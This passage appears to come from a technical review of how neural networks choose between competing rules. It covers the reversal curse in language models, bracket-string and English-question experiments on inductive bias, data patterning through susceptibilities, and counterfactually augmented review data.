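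Not every sentence has a valid reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is valid only if the relation is also replaced by its inverse where necessary. For example, "Alice is Bob's mother" becomes "Bob is Alice's child". "Rex is a dog" has no such reversal, because it does not mean that any dog is Rex. A model that reversed every sentence it learned would make many mistakes, so it has to learn which relations can be reversed and what their inverses are.

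Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained an existing language model further, on invented facts about celebrities. For 30 facts the name came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these percentages of correct answers to questions in new wordings:

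| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Berglund and colleagues checked whether training on facts with the name first made the correct name even slightly more likely after a description. They compared its probability with that of a random name from the data and found no detectable difference for any of the four sizes of GPT-3 they tested.

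The same training set contained 30 other facts in both orders, with 30 wordings of each order. Berglund and colleagues included them to help the model learn that such facts are reversible, much as the complete digits might have taught the networks about rotation. These examples did not help with the remaining facts. Reverse accuracy was also zero with a larger dataset of about 40,000 documents, which had 100 facts in each group and 100 wordings per fact, although the team tried it only on the smallest model.

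A third experiment included many more complete cases. Berglund and colleagues trained models from Meta's open Llama family on 1,100 instructions for answering particular questions. For 1,000 of these, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer. The models answered more than 80% of the remaining 100 questions correctly when the instructions put the question before the answer, but less than 7% when the answer came first.

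Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 models of every size could reverse a fact almost perfectly when it was in the prompt along with three worked examples. They suggest that the problem lies in how training stores a fact. Learning "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B after A, but doesn't require it to predict A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) likewise traces the failure partly to the training objective.

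The effect on facts learned from ordinary text is harder to measure. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, so they treat this evidence as tentative. Common facts probably appear in both orders in a large collection of text, which would hide the problem.

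### Remedies for the reversal curse

The direct solution is to train on both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. With the same compute as standard training, this did far better on reversal tasks. The method works by supplying both directions of every fact, which completes the fact's orbit, so it does not show that a model can learn reversal from some facts and apply it to others.

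In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested that more directly. Their simplest dataset had 20,000 facts, built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations. They trained small models from scratch on 99% of the facts in both directions and on the other 200 in the forward direction only. A model trained to predict the next word still had close to 0% accuracy on the missing reversals. A pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, trained with the same objective, also failed on three sets of invented facts in ordinary language.

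Masking, in which the training procedure hides part of a sentence and the model has to fill it in, gave much better results. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried it with BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, and with a left-to-right model that received a masked copy of each sentence before the full one. BERT correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about invented celebrities, and the left-to-right model answered 45.0%. On the simplest dataset, small models trained with either kind of masking scored 99.5% or more.

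But masking the first name in "A is B" makes the model predict A from B, which is the reversed task. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never masked that name, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check. They also found that the models' internal activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reversal. A linear classifier could not reliably tell the change in activity between a fact and its reversal from the change between that fact and certain other facts. This suggests that the models stored each direction separately, though a more complicated link between them remains possible.

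*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that comes closer to making a model infer the missing direction. The remedy is to add training sentences that are true by definition, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences contain no new information about who is married to whom, but they change which solution the model learns.

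Ma and colleagues proved this for a transformer with one layer. Suppose it learns that Alice's husband is Bob. Its weights include a table of how strongly each input name predicts each output name. Training on the forward fact raises the entry from Alice to Bob, but leaves Bob's entries for all possible wives equal. The added sentences raise the entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Gradient descent tends toward weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be smaller for simpler patterns. If those three entries are 1 and the entry from Bob to Alice is 0, the 2 × 2 table has a norm of √5, or about 2.24. Raising the last entry to 1 lowers the norm to 2, so gradient descent tends to fill in the link from Bob to Alice.

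The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which idealises what pretraining might teach. In experiments, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. Reverse accuracy was about zero after training on the forward facts alone, and about 50% with the added sentences.

The results depended heavily on the details of the method. Sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in the pretrained model. It had to be trained on sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which already uses the reverse relation with the correct answer and only avoids naming Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers (a token is the unit of text a model processes), but only 10% when the names were three tokens long. Some models also learned a proxy rule of repeating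 the name in the question, so they answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

Ma and colleagues showed that a model can infer a missing direction from suitable facts about the same people. They added these sentences for every couple, so their result does not show that reversal carries over from some couples to others. The inference is still more than the digit networks achieved, and it depended on both the added data and the bias of training.

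### What pretraining may change

The digit networks and the language models failed in much the same way. Both learned from many examples shown in every version, yet did badly on the missing version of other examples. For digits, developers can add poses between two existing poses until the gap is small. This remedy doesn't work for facts because a fact has only two orders, with no intermediate ones to add, and extra wordings in one order do not bring the model closer to the other.

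Pretraining could help by changing which inputs a model represents as similar. In the kernel theory, an answer learned for one version of an input spreads to others that are close to it. If pretraining has given two versions similar internal representations, further training on one should affect the other, even if the raw inputs look very different. Perin and Deny suggest that pretraining on pairs of transformed images might help for this reason, and note that some such methods generalize rotations to new object classes to some extent.

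The results for GPT-3 fit this explanation. The model could answer questions in unfamiliar wordings when the order matched. Pretraining may have made different wordings of a fact similar, although the 30 wordings in the fine-tuning data must also have helped. Pretraining did not make the two orders of a fact similar enough for learning to carry over between them, even though it had taught the model to reverse a sentence in the prompt. A model can therefore apply a symmetry to text it reads without applying it to what it learns in training.

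The 2026 studies used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest current systems. They still give developers a reason to test any symmetry they care about on partial orbits. For example, developers training a model to give the same answer whatever the user's opinion can include both versions of the question for some topics and only one for others, then test the model on the missing versions. A similar question is whether a model trained to resist some kinds of misleading hint also resists a new kind.

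## Choosing between two rules that both fit: brackets and English questions

Adding examples on which the competing rules disagree worked in CoinRun, but developers can't always do this. Experiments with bracket strings and English questions show that examples on which the rules agree can also affect which rule a model learns, through its inductive bias.

### Two ways to check brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit their training data. Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Nested also requires that no bracket closes before a partner has opened, as in a correctly written formula. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n,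 the rules are:

- Equal-Count: o(n) = c(n)
- Nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | training |
| `(())))` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | out-of-distribution test only |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. The out-of-distribution test has 1,000 strings that satisfy only Equal-Count. Li and colleagues treat Nested as the correct rule, so a model scores 1 if it rejects all of these strings and 0 if it accepts them all.

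The two rules have different symmetries. Shuffling a string doesn't change its bracket counts, so its label under Equal-Count stays the same, but its label under Nested can change, as when `()` becomes `)(`. Developers could therefore distinguish the rules by shuffling nested strings and labelling the results according to the rule they want, but this adds strings on which the rules disagree.

Mirroring the training strings does not distinguish between the two rules. Mirroring reverses a string and swaps each bracket for its partner, so `(())()` becomes `()(())`. A string can be drawn as a path that goes up one step for each opening bracket and down one for each closing bracket. Equal-Count accepts the string if the path ends at height zero, and Nested accepts it if the path also never drops below zero. Mirroring a path that ends at zero reverses the order of its heights, so a nested string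 stays nested. A string with unequal counts still has unequal counts after mirroring. Mirrored training strings therefore still satisfy both rules or neither.

Li and colleagues trained 270 models on this ambiguous data. All of them classified at least 99% of new strings like those in training correctly, but on the test strings most fell into two clusters, one for each rule. A third, smaller cluster accepted a test string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. That shortcut wrongly accepts half of the training strings that a model should reject, so these models must have used it only on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training.

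Which rule a model learned depended on the number of layers, the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training) and the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. One-layer models never learned Nested, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer models. Weight decay pushed two-layer models toward Nested and three-layer models toward Equal-Count. If weight decay favours simple rules, which of these two is simpler depends on the network.

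### The local learning coefficient

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) set out to calculate which training strings would shift models from one rule to the other. They call this the reverse of interpretability, which studies what a trained network does internally. They start from the Bayesian formula for a proxy's lead that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use. Complexity in that formula is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely training must set a network's weights to reach a particular solution.

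Suppose a network has reached weights w* that no nearby weights improve on. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Making the tolerance ε half as large shrinks this volume, and λ measures by how much:

λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε goes to 0

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights within the tolerance ε form an interval of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides the width by √2, so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ has a flatter bottom and gives λ = 1/4, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. When a solution has a low λ, many changes to its weights leave its answers almost as good. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that "simpler" in this theory means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

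Both bracket rules fit the training data perfectly, so the part of the formula that depends on the loss drops out. For two such solutions A and B, the log-odds after n examples are roughly

log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) log n

The odds in favour of A are therefore about n to the power (λ_B − λ_A). For the 200,000 strings in the bracket data, a difference of 0.1 in λ would give odds of about 3.4 to 1, and a difference of 0.5 about 450 to 1. So raising the λ of the unwanted solution, or lowering that of the wanted one, should make the wanted one more likely.

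Wang and Murfet estimate λ by adding random noise to a trained model's weights while keeping them close to their trained values. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by a constant. Because the loss is an average over the training strings, the estimate depends on which strings are in the data, even if both rules give the same answer on all of them.

### From a desired rule to the data

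A solution's susceptibility to a string x is the rate at which its estimated complexity changes when x gets slightly more weight in the training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. Measuring it does not require retraining the model. While the noise moves the weights around, one records the loss on x and the loss on the data as a whole, and calculates

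χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L)

Here φ is the rise in loss near the solution, ℓ_x is the loss on string x, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Doing this for both solutions and many strings gives a matrix χ with a row for each solution and a column for each string. If dh lists small changes to the weights of the strings, the two complexities change by

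dμ = χ dh

Wang and Murfet want to go the other way, from a desired change in complexity to the data that produces it:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

The pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change to the data that has the desired effect. To favour Nested, the desired effect is to lower its complexity by ε and raise Equal-Count's by ε. If the two rows of χ are orthogonal and equally long, each string's weight changes in proportion to its susceptibility gap (Equal-Count's susceptibility minus Nested's).

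For example, suppose there are only two strings, a and b. Adding one unit of weight to a raises Nested's complexity by 2, adding one unit to b raises Equal-Count's by 2, and neither change affects the other solution's complexity. Moving ε/2 of weight from a to b then produces exactly the desired change. Real rows will not meet the two conditions exactly, so Wang and Murfet use the gap as an approximation.

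### Strings that almost pass

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 random training strings on 30 of the models from the earlier study. They then compared the three models that followed Nested most closely with the three that followed Equal-Count most closely. Two recognizable types of string stood out among those with the largest gaps:

- An "almost nested" string is a properly nested one with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Models that followed Nested had high susceptibility to these.
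- An "almost equal" string has two brackets too many of one kind, and its path runs mostly below zero, as in `)()())`. Models that followed Equal-Count had high susceptibility to these.

Both rules reject both types of string. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each type and used them to replace other strings that a model should reject. They then trained 100 new models on each of the three data sets.

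| Training data | Added strings as a share of all strings to reject | Mean score on the test (1 = Nested, 0 = Equal-Count) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | about 37% | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | about 70% | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The strings drove models away from Nested, even though a developer might well have added them to teach that rule. `(())` and `(())))` look like a good sensitivity pair for proper nesting, but a model can also tell them apart by counting. The usual advice to add hard negative examples can therefore backfire when the proxy rule also classifies them correctly.

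The "almost equal" strings moved models toward Nested, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had planned. They chose these strings to raise the complexity of Equal-Count. In the 15 earlier models they measured, the complexity of both solutions fell instead, but it fell far more for Nested, so the difference between the two still moved in the desired direction. They suggest that the linear approximation may not have held, because it describes very small changes in the data. These changes were very large, since only about 500 in 100,000 randomly generated strings are "almost nested" and about 3,700 are "almost equal".

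The result may have a simpler explanation. An "almost equal" string breaks the nesting condition at many positions, so it is easy to reject by checking nesting and hard to reject by counting. An "almost nested" string breaks the condition only at its last two positions. Someone who noticed this difference might have picked the same strings without using susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet did not compare their strings with strings chosen by intuition, so the experiment shows that such data can select a rule, but not that their method is needed to find it.

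The argument also assumes that ordinary training arrives at the solutions that Bayesian inference would favour. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some support, and count their own results as further evidence for it. *Math for AI safety* cites work that derives stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), however, says there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer solutions with more slack, and develops a theory for a variant that adds random noise to each step. The bracket models did move in the predicted direction under ordinary training, but one of the two shifts arose in an unplanned way, so this is only moderate support.

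Wang and Murfet also applied the method to the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit is a set of attention heads that continue repeated phrases, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". Giving no weight to the words most closely tied to the circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming. Giving those words four times the usual weight made it form earlier, and often with three induction heads instead of one or two. The bracket experiment is the stronger test, because training that gives no credit for continuing repeated phrases is unlikely to teach a model to do it.

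Measuring the language model's susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training it. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure susceptibilities. The more basic difficulty is that the method needs trained models known to follow each rule, so someone must already have identified the proxy and have a test that reveals it.

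Li and colleagues found that inspecting a model's attention heads might partly replace such a test. Some models had a head that singled out the positions where a training string broke the nesting condition, or the positions where it did not, and these models were more likely to follow Nested on the test strings. Such heads correlate with following Nested but do not necessarily cause it. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns of models with the more common kind of head, the models followed Nested more closely.

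### Turning statements into questions

English questions involve a similar choice between a rule about order and a rule about nesting. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front: "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" At least two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't"). The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

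For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", whereas the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The statement has centre embedding, meaning that a clause ("who doesn't sing") comes between the main clause's subject and verb. In the first sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, which is called right branching.

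Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch on 50,000 questions that all fit both rules. The training data could also include a side task, repeating statements. This task doesn't involve choosing an auxiliary, so it could include statements with centre embedding without showing which auxiliary to move in a question. Qin and colleagues varied the statements in the side task and trained 50 models with different seeds on each version.

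Every model formed familiar kinds of question perfectly. Without the side task of copying statements, or with only right-branching statements in it, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured that rule. As with the brackets, the data that determined which rule the models learned contained no example on which the rules disagreed.

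Copying probably matters because a language model learns to predict every word in its training text, including the statement it is about to repeat. In a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary directly follows its subject, so the preceding word is usually enough to predict whether the auxiliary is singular or plural. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause separates the two, and the model has to keep track of the subject across it. A model that can do this already has most of what it needs to find the main auxiliary.

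A comparison of training objectives supports this explanation. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained models either to predict every word or to produce only part of the answer, such as the question or its first auxiliary. On English questions, models that predicted every word averaged about 75% on sentences where the rules disagree, while the best alternative reached 60%, even after a search over model sizes. But on two of the other tasks, one alternative did as well as predicting every word, so the objective is only part of the explanation.

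Ahuja and colleagues also offer a Bayesian account. They compared how probable two kinds of grammar were, given the training sentences and a preference for short grammars. One kind builds sentences as trees, and the other builds them word by word. Models tended to generalize hierarchically when the tree grammar was more probable, and didn't in a case where it wasn't. A rule that looks more complicated for one task can be simpler for the data as a whole. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why models usually learn the linear rule first, or why models trained with different random seeds generalize differently.

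Qin and colleagues found a similar effect in tense inflection, where a model changes a sentence from the past to the present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles" to agree with "zebra", but a linear rule that uses the nearest noun gives "smile". If both nouns are singular or both are plural, the two rules give the same verb, so centre-embedded sentences can appear in the main task without showing which rule is correct. When 5% of the training sentences had centre embedding, most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most learned the hierarchical rule.

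### How far the evidence carries

The side task and the questions used the same made-up fragment of English, with a vocabulary of 72 items. Evidence from a different language has a much weaker effect. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on another language and then on English text from which they had removed sentences favouring the hierarchical rule for verb agreement. The text in the first language contained either many such sentences or none. They then tested how often the model preferred a grammatical English sentence to an ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 50%.

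| First language | Accuracy without the evidence (%) | Accuracy with the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04 | 61.49 |
| German | 52.83 | 54.52 |
| Russian | 51.07 | 52.11 |
| Japanese | 51.24 | 51.77 |

The gain was modest even when the first language was also English, and tiny for Japanese. On a second, smaller test, evidence in German lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues also repeated the English experiment with different codes for the same words in the second stage, so the two stages shared no vocabulary. The evidence from the first stage then clearly failed to carry over. The model had apparently tied much of what it learned about sentence structure to particular words. Larger models with more training may do better, but developers who hope to teach a rule in one domain and rely on it in another should test whether it transfers.

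### Adding examples that rule out the proxy

Ahuja and colleagues compared ambiguous data with data that fits only one of the rules. They first trained models on 100,000 ambiguous examples and switched off attention heads to look for smaller networks inside them. In one partly trained model that correctly answered 30% of the questions where the two rules differ, they found a subnetwork that answered all of them correctly and another that consistently followed the linear rule. Both kinds of subnetwork remained detectable until the end of training, even as the full models came to follow the hierarchical rule more closely.

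They then added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. The full model learned this rule perfectly within a few thousand training steps, and a search over 128 settings of the procedure found no linear subnetwork. Adding examples that fit only the linear rule had the opposite effect, and the search found no hierarchical subnetwork. However, the search can miss subnetworks. In models with one attention head per layer, it generally found neither subnetwork, although these models got about 70% of the disputed questions right.

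These examples made up about 9% of the enlarged data set, and the experiment does not show how few would have been enough. The centre-embedded statements in the side task make the hierarchical rule more likely, but the linear rule still fits the data perfectly, so some models can still learn it. Examples on which the rules disagree raise the training loss of any model that follows the linear rule, so they are the safer choice where developers can get them with correct answers.

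### Mixed data and unstable training

Many data sets contain examples that favour each rule, and these mixtures gave the least predictable results. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded statements in the side task and tested each model every 2,000 steps. Some models settled on one rule, while others swung back and forth on the disputed questions for the rest of training, while still answering the familiar kinds perfectly. All the stable models ended up near 0% or 100% on the disputed questions. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable models settled on one rule and some on the other, despite having the same training data.

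Small changes in the mix of statements had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule considerably less likely. Models trained with only 1% centre-embedded statements reliably learned the linear rule. When Qin and colleagues removed that last 1%, accuracy rose from 0% to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries, so these models had learned neither rule. Apparently, the training data had to include a few of the harder sentences for models to learn any general rule.

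The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied the number of structures among them. With fewer than five structures, models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had copied and similar ones, but guessed on very different ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Repeating a few structures with new words is therefore a poor substitute for adding new structures, much as extra wordings of a fact did not help models reverse it.

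### Why one training run is not enough

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 models with different seeds in each setting of the question task. Even when all the copied statements had centre embedding, some models learned the linear rule and others the hierarchical one. When 90% of the statements had centre embedding, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the disputed questions, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% can therefore mean that every model is unreliable, or that most models follow the intended rule and the rest follow the proxy.

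Larger language models can split in this way too. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset their last layers to random values and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the mix was multiple-choice questions, the 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group that learned to answer in the required format and a group that never did. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it. Greater size removed the split here, but these models were learning a skill or failing to, rather than choosing between two rules. In the English question task, the six-layer models split more sharply than the three-layer ones.

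These splits make small experiments hard to interpret. If a change to the data leads to the intended rule in 55% of runs, five runs will all succeed about 5% of the time, and the change will look reliable. Small experiments can also miss a real effect. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, the mean score rose from 0.310 to 0.497. If every model scored exactly 0 or 1, that rise would be almost three standard errors with their 100 models per data set, but only about 0.6 with five. Their sample is a little less informative than 100 independent runs, because they combined ten seeds with ten orderings of the data instead of drawing 100 of each.

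Ahuja and colleagues used only five seeds per experiment, so their average of about 75% is a rough estimate. More recent work often uses more. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), for example, reports results for 120 training sets with 14 seeds each. Few developers can afford to train a large model that many times. They usually train it once, and if their data only makes one rule more likely, they find out which rule the model learned only after training.

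## Reviews rewritten to reverse their verdict

Changing the meaning of ordinary text has usually taken a person, whereas a program can move a coin or generate bracket strings on which two rules disagree. To make counterfactually augmented data, people edit a labelled example just enough to change its correct label. Developers then train a model on both versions, which form a sensitivity pair.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,440 IMDb film reviews so that each fit the opposite verdict. Earlier researchers had used programs to swap gendered words, but reversing a verdict took human judgement. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One review gave a film 3 stars out of 10 and mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie".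 The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

A rule based only on the unchanged words gives both versions of a review the same verdict, so it must get one of them wrong. The pair therefore excludes "reviews of sports films are negative" and every other rule of this kind, whether or not anyone had thought of it. It does not exclude a rule based on the word "worst" or one based only on the star rating.

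Over many pairs, the unchanged words stop correlating with the verdict. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 70 of them negative. If the workers never change the word, it also appears in the 100 edited versions, 70 of them positive. The combined data has "horror" in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, relied on "horror" and "romantic" when trained on only the original or only the edited reviews, but not when trained on both.

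The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for a linear classifier and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
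| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. When trained only on edited reviews, it did poorly on the originals, because "horror" was then associated with praise. Trained on both kinds, it did well on both, though it scored 1.4 points lower on original reviews than when trained on 3,400 originals. Adding thousands more originals was a poor substitute for adding edited reviews. BERT had less room to improve, perhaps because its pretraining had included text in which the proxies did not predict the verdict.

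The scores on edited reviews may overstate the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. BERT, when trained to tell edited reviews from originals, was right 77% of the time, so the edits had a recognizable style. Tests on other kinds of text are better evidence. Training on both versions of the reviews, rather than on the same number of originals, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

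### Edits that did not help

The method has done worse on natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SNLI, a large data set for this task, crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label and left cues to that label in the text. Kaushik and colleagues found that a model shown only the hypotheses could label 69% of them correctly, about twice the rate for guessing. They had workers edit either the premise or the hypothesis to change the label.

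In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a model like BERT with more pretraining, on these 8,300 original and edited examples and, separately, on 8,300 unedited examples. They tested both versions on sentence pairs from other kinds of text. The edited set gave no advantage over the unedited set, though both beat the 1,700 originals alone. The edited set also contained less varied language, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. If editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as other research suggests, there is little reason to pay for edits.

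Huang and colleagues still consider such edits useful for testing. To build a contrast set, experts edit test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. Each example takes them one to three minutes. A common measure is consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both the original and the edited example right. If there are two possible answers and every edit reverses the correct one, a model that ignores the edited words has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of zero.

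Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that the results are poor because the model learns to ignore whatever the editors leave unchanged. Suppose a premise describes two children eating a pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "eating" to "drinking". The number of children matters too, but "two" now appears in one entailment and one contradiction, so the model learns to ignore it, just as it learned to ignore "horror". It then fails when a hypothesis mentions three children.

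They make this precise with a linear model that has three groups of features: relevant ones that the editors change, relevant ones that they leave alone, and irrelevant ones. In the combined data, the last two groups have no connection with the label, so both get a weight of zero. Whether training on the combined data beats training without edits depends on how much of the relevant signal the editors changed. If the editors changed a quarter of it, the average squared gap from the ideal model's output is 0.30 in this set-up, compared with 0.17 without any edits, but the gap falls to zero if they changed all of it.

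Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples with 700 edits of one type. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new examples of that type, but 67.8% on edits that replaced a few words and 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on the same three tests. With the same amount of data, including more types of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources. Narrow edits may be less of a problem for film reviews because reversing a long review means changing many of its opinions, while changing one word is often enough to reverse a short hypothesis.

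The edits also strengthened an existing proxy. In the original data, hypotheses with "not" or "no" were more likely to be contradictions, and the edits made this imbalance worse. On examples with a harmless negation added, accuracy was 49.6% after training with the edits and 57.5% after training without them.

### When the text causes the label

An alternative is to penalize a model during training for relying on something irrelevant, which requires no edited text. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what the penalty should measure. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f has counterfactual invariance to Z when changing Z alone would never change its prediction:

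f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Ordinary data never contains both versions of a text, so nobody can check directly whether a predictor is invariant. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

A film reviewer first forms a verdict, which is the label, and then writes text to explain it. Suppose that 70% of horror reviews and 30% of romance reviews are negative. A perfect classifier will reproduce these shares, so its output will be correlated with genre even if it ignores genre. Forcing the shares to be equal would make it misclassify some reviews. But among reviews with the same label Y, the classifier's output f(X) should not depend on the genre Z, so the condition is that f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

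When a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, the text comes before the label. Suppose Z is now the review's sentiment, readers value detail, and detail is unrelated to sentiment. Suppose also that book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote more generously. A predictor that scores only detail gives positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores, so f(X) is independent of Z. Among reviews voted helpful, however, f(X) depends on Z, because negative reviews received fewer of the book buyers' generous votes and so tended to need more detail to be voted helpful. The condition for film reviews, which requires independence within each such group, would therefore wrongly penalize this predictor. That condition can still be the right one when the text comes first, if sentiment and votes are linked only through how the reviews were selected.

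In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to recognize reviews of clothing, a task in which the product category shapes the text. They then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to these swaps, and the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive. Even enforcing the right condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because the condition concerns averages over many texts. The method also requires a record of Z for every training example, so someone must already have identified the proxy, whereas editors who rewrite reviews need to know only what the label depends on.

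### The limits of balancing

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, since even "amazing" can appear in a negative review. They ask when edited examples meet this standard on their own, without the originals. If 70% of the reviews containing a word are negative and every edit reverses the verdict, 30% of the edited reviews containing it are negative, so the word still predicts the label. If half of the edits reverse the verdict, the share is 50% and the word no longer predicts the label.

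Under strong assumptions about how people edit, reversing the label half the time is provably the only practical way to remove single-word cues. In a contrast set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the verdict, the edited reviews had about as many of these cues as the originals. Almost none remained in a set of yes/no reading questions where, for a typical word, about 43% of edits changed the answer. These results favour mixing sensitivity pairs with invariance pairs, which researchers have also done for reward models.

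Removing single-word cues still leaves combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example with four training phrases:

| Phrase | Verdict |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

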